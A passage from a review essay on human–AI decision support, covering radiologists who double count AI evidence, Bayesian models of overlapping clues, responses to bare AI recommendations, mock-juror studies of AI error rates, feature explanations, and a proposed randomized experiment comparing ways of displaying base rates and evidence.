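Giving the AI too little weight would not cause harm by itself. If the radiologist allowed for the overlap but gave the AI only a quarter of its proper weight, the estimate would fall from 40% to 39% instead of 35%, which is still an improvement. In the example, underweighting also limits the harm from double counting, because the radiologist ends at 50% instead of 72%. Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more without correcting the double counting could therefore make such cases worse.

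The experiment produced the same pattern. When the AI's figure was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their probabilities on average, although a correct combination would have lowered them. The researchers also sorted the readings by how the independence error would affect them. The average error across all readings was about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| If the radiologist treats the AI as independent | Share of readings | Change in error with the AI |
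|---|---|---|
| The estimate moves the right way and not too far | 25% | −0.095 |
| The estimate moves the right way but too far | 52% | +0.032 |
| The estimate moves the wrong way | 23% | +0.042 |

The three changes nearly cancel out when weighted by their shares. Some of the differences between rows could come from ordinary variation between two readings of the same X-ray, because the sorting depends on the reading without the AI, but that variation cannot explain why radiologists did worse when the AI's own figure was in the middle of the range. Radiologists revised downwards when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, which counts against the explanation that they only ever revise upwards, perhaps for fear of being sued.

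These results give reason to doubt that displaying the weight of evidence separately would help. The best-fitting version of the formula divides the AI's odds by the base-rate odds, just as the antibiotic web application does. The radiologists therefore acted as if they had already removed the base rate from the AI's figure. Telling them that the X-ray multiplied the odds by 3.9 would give them the number they were already misusing. They needed to know how much the AI's figure added to their own reading, which in the example is a factor of 0.8.

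None of the three main versions of the formula described a radiologist who counts the base rate twice, so the experiment doesn't show how common that mistake is.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should read each X-ray, given the cost of a radiologist's time and of a missed diagnosis. The best policy gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see the AI's figure. If radiologists had combined the information correctly, the best policy would have given many more cases to radiologists with AI help. The researchers tested one AI system that outputs probabilities and leave open whether the finding extends to generative AI.

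### How much overlap makes advice harmful

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) worked out mathematically when double counting outweighs the benefit of AI advice. In their model, the person and the AI each average a set of equally reliable clues, some of which they share. The overlap is the fraction of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how reliable each average is but treats the two as independent.

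If the overlap is below one half, the AI always helps. Above one half, it helps only if the AI has enough clues:

minimum number of clues = (clues the prior is worth + person's clues) × (2 × overlap − 1)

Suppose a doctor has ten clues and a prior worth ten more. If the overlap is 60%, the AI needs more than 20 × 0.2 = 4 clues to help.

Suppose the AI has five clues. If the doctor already has one of them, the AI's advice reduces the doctor's average squared error by about 14%, whether or not the doctor allows for the overlap. If the doctor already has four of them, using the advice perfectly would reduce the error by 1.4%, but treating it as independent evidence would increase the error by 5.6%.

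The damage can be much greater for a rare disease. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI that each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from one of them means a 6.5% chance of disease, and independent flags from both raise it to 83%. If the AI's flag only repeated the doctor's, the chance would still be 6.5%, and a doctor who took it for confirmation would greatly overestimate the chance of disease.

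The theory assumes that people give the AI's advice full weight. The radiologists did not, so the theory probably overstates the harm for people like them. Amin and colleagues suggest two remedies but have not tested them on people. Developers could train AI systems to predict what people miss, or design displays that separate new information from information the user already has. Separating new from known information is different from separating base rates from case-specific evidence, and it is what users of the Epic sepsis model needed, because the model's inputs included their own orders.

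### Responses to a bare recommendation

Many systems give a recommendation without a probability. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied how people respond to such advice. They showed 377 US residents up to 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that the person in each was over 21 when it was taken. An AI assistant then gave its assessment, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and the participants could change their answers.

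The participants changed their answers most when the recommendation contradicted a confident opinion, less when they had been unsure, and hardly at all when it agreed with a confident opinion. For example, after an "over 21" recommendation, people who had already put the chance of "over 21" above about 62% typically kept their answer.

The log-odds formula that fitted the radiologists predicts a different pattern. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises 50% to 75%, but raises 5% to only 14%. Kovach and colleagues found that two other rules predicted the participants' answers better. In one, a participant treats the recommendation as a condition to satisfy. Somebody who already thinks the person in the photograph is probably over 21 meets the condition and has no reason to change their estimate, while somebody who said 5% must raise theirs a lot.

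On that account, people do not treat the AI's agreement as independent confirmation. An independent source with a ratio of 3 should raise 80% to 92%. Staying at 80% may be sensible, though, since the participant and the AI judged the same photograph. The two experiments differ in who took part and in what the AI told them, so the weights estimated for radiologists may not apply to people using software that gives only a recommendation.

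Kovach and colleagues also tested disclosure by telling about half of the participants how the developers had trained the model, how accurate it was overall, and how often it gave each recommendation for people over and under 21. The recommendation rates for the two age groups determine the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence. Neither group of participants was told the base rate, which was one half. Knowing the strength of the evidence was not enough to make people follow Bayes' rule. The same three patterns appeared with and without the disclosure, and the log-odds formula did worse than the other two rules in both cases.

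Jurors face a harder version of this task when a forensic expert reports only a likelihood ratio. Suppose an expert testifies that a partial DNA match is 1,000 times more probable if the defendant left the trace than if someone else did. If any of 10,000 people in the town could have left it, the prior odds are 1:9,999 and the probability that the defendant left it is about 9%. A juror who mistakes 1,000 for the final odds would put that probability at 99.9%. A display that gave only the weight of evidence would likewise leave a doctor to supply the base rate.

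### Ten practitioners and the prior

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues gave people both the prior and the weights, using a tool built on their weight-of-evidence algorithm. They interviewed ten machine-learning practitioners, who completed a tutorial of about 40 minutes and then used the tool to answer questions about a model that sorted news articles into six categories, such as "Business" and "Lifestyle".

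Seven of the ten participants struggled with prior probabilities in the tutorial. The participants spent about a third of their tutorial time on that topic, and most of them ended up ignoring the priors or using them incorrectly. They worked with machine learning, but on average they rated their familiarity with log odds at 3.2 out of 7.

Even so, the participants correctly answered later questions for which the priors were relevant. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest that participants may have used the information indirectly, for instance by reading the class probabilities on the screen. If so, they may have relied on these final probabilities, and the separate prior may have added little. The study had no comparison group that saw only the final probabilities, so we can't tell whether the separate prior helped.

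Some participants also took a negative weight of evidence to mean that the feature itself had a negative value, and two gave wrong answers as a result. A doctor might similarly misread a negative weight beside a blood test as a negative test result. Simple wording such as "makes the disease less likely" would avoid this.

### Error rates and mock jurors

A developer could instead disclose how often the system is wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes a randomized experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors. In one of the two hypothetical cases, a patient was suing a radiologist who had missed bleeding in the patient's brain. The table shows how many participants sided with the patient.

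| What the participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, with its error rate | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Learning the error rate lowered the share of participants who blamed the radiologist by about 17 percentage points. Brown University reports that learning error rates also made participants more sympathetic to radiologists who had contradicted the AI. Bernstein attributes this to people's tendency to think of AI as "magic" until they learn that it makes mistakes.

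This is good evidence that people respond to a simple number about an AI system's reliability, but it doesn't test whether the number helps people oversee the AI. The participants assigned blame knowing that the patient had a bleed. A radiologist has to decide whether to trust the AI before anyone knows the answer, and a number that makes jurors more forgiving may not improve that decision.

The number was the false omission rate, the share of the AI's negative results that are wrong. It also depends on both the base rate and the quality of the AI. Suppose an AI system detects 90% of bleeds and wrongly flags 5% of healthy scans. Its false omission rate is 0.2% where 2% of patients have a bleed, but 2.6% where 20% do. A lawyer could honestly quote either figure for the same software, depending on which hospital the figure came from.

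The way a radiologist uses the AI can also affect blame. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up that used the same hypothetical case but varied the workflow instead. According to AJMC (2026), it is still unknown whether having the radiologist read the scan twice would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

In the Loomis case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court required a warning that is a disclosure of this general kind but gives no error rate. The mock-juror results suggest that including an error rate might influence judges, though judges have more experience weighing evidence than most jurors.

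### Feature explanations and wrong advice

A display of case-specific evidence would look much like a list of attribution scores, which researchers on AI advice call a feature explanation. They have tested these explanations for years, hoping that people would notice bad reasons and reject bad advice. But *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) cites several experiments in which people who saw feature explanations were more likely to follow wrong advice than people who saw only the AI's prediction.

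To find out why, Chen and colleagues had 26 participants think aloud while predicting people's incomes and classifying biographies. Feature explanations did not make the participants more accurate than they were without AI, and led them to rely too much on the AI when it was wrong. Explanations that showed two similar cases from the training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each, worked better. Participants who saw them relied less on wrong advice and did better than either they or the AI did alone.

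The participants overruled the AI for three kinds of reason:

- They already had a strong opinion about the answer.
- They saw that the AI had given weight to a feature that they thought should not matter.
- They knew of a limitation that made the AI unreliable in that case.

A list of weights helps only with the second, and only if the user knows what the weights should be. A doctor who sees that an abnormal test multiplied the odds by 4 needs some idea of the right factor to tell whether 4 is too high. Two similar patients with known outcomes are easier to judge. They are in effect a reference class, too small to give a rate but large enough to show that the AI gets such cases wrong.

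The evidence for examples is weaker than the evidence against feature explanations. The study was small, and 42% of its participants considered themselves experts in machine learning or AI tools. Chen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which examples did worse than feature explanations.

The effort of checking may be part of the problem. Chen and colleagues describe research by Vasconcelos and others, which found that people weigh the work of checking an explanation against the ease of deferring to the AI. Buçinca and others found that making people slow down and think reduced their reliance on wrong advice, but people disliked the measures used to do this. A base rate with a named population is at least quick to check, because a doctor can see whether the figure came from another hospital.

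### Evidence without a recommendation

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023) proposes a more radical change, called evaluative AI, in which the software doesn't have to make a recommendation. The user picks a hypothesis, such as a diagnosis, and asks for the evidence for and against it. The software may also help rule out unlikely options.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used weight of evidence to build a system that shows people the evidence for and against each hypothesis. They compared it with a system that gave a recommendation and one that gave only an explanation. People who saw the evidence for and against each hypothesis made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI, but they were slightly more likely to ignore good advice than people who received a recommendation.

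This is the most encouraging result for showing people the weight of evidence. But the systems compared in the experiment differed both in what evidence they showed and in whether they gave a recommendation, so the improvement could have come from making people reach their own conclusion. The experiment does not show whether seeing the base rate and the evidence separately beside a recommendation would have helped the same people.

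### The missing comparison

No randomized experiment seems to have compared showing a single combined probability with showing the base rate and case-specific evidence separately, although one may exist in the medical or forensic literature. Either display could mislead, so separating the two parts might only replace one error with another. For example, the general clinic's patient over 65 with an abnormal test has a 20% risk. A doctor who sees only "20%" could count the base rate twice. A doctor who has already reached 20% from the same findings, and then reads that these findings multiply the odds by 12, could count them twice and end at 75%.

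An experiment to settle this could use patients whose outcomes are already known. Each doctor would read a case, give a probability and a decision, see the AI's output, and then give both again. The researchers would randomly assign each doctor to one of five displays:

1. "20%."
2. "20%", with a note of similar length to the other displays about how the developers built the software. This would show whether extra text of any kind changes behaviour.
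3. "20%. Of 10,000 patients at the general clinic, 200 had the disease."
4. The same as the third display, with "This patient's findings multiply the odds by 12."
5. The same as the fourth display, with "The findings are age over 65 and an abnormal test."

Oversight means catching mistakes, so some of the AI's outputs would have to be wrong in known ways.

| Case | Correct response | Displays that could help |
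|---|---|---|
| The AI uses the general clinic's base rate at the referral clinic | Raise 20% to 75% | 3, 4 and 5 |
| The AI has ignored a scan that the doctor can see | Adjust for the scan | 5 |
| The AI is right and has used the same findings as the doctor | Keep 20% | 5 |

If the fourth display made doctors worse in the last kind of case, it would confirm that showing a weight of evidence alone encourages double counting. The researchers should also make some of the disclosures false, for example by listing a scan that the AI never used, because language models' explanations are often inaccurate accounts of how the models reached their answers. A display that helps when it is accurate could do more harm than good if doctors believe it just as readily when it is false.

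*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two ways of losing accuracy: following the AI too often or too seldom, and following it in the wrong cases, which the paper calls discrimination loss. Counting how often doctors follow the AI would therefore not be an adequate measure of success.

Suppose a doctor and an AI system disagree about 200 patients, and in each case one of them is right. In 100 cases the scan is clear, and the AI is right about 90 of them. In the other 100 the history is unusual, and the AI is right about 30. A doctor who followed the AI only when the scan was clear would be right 160 times. A doctor who always followed it would be right 120 times, and the loss of 40 would come entirely from relying on it too much. A doctor who followed it in a random half of each group would be right only 100 times. This doctor follows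 the AI as often as the first, so the whole loss of 60 comes from failing to tell the two kinds of case apart. A useful disclosure should reduce the loss from that failure.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of faulty outputs that doctors catch, the experiment would need about 385 independent judgments for each display. Judgments by the same doctor are not independent, so it would need more judgments than that. If each doctor saw 20 faulty outputs and a tenth of the variation came from differences between doctors, each display would need about 56 doctors. The total for all five displays would be 280, only somewhat more than the 227 radiologists whom Agarwal and colleagues recruited.
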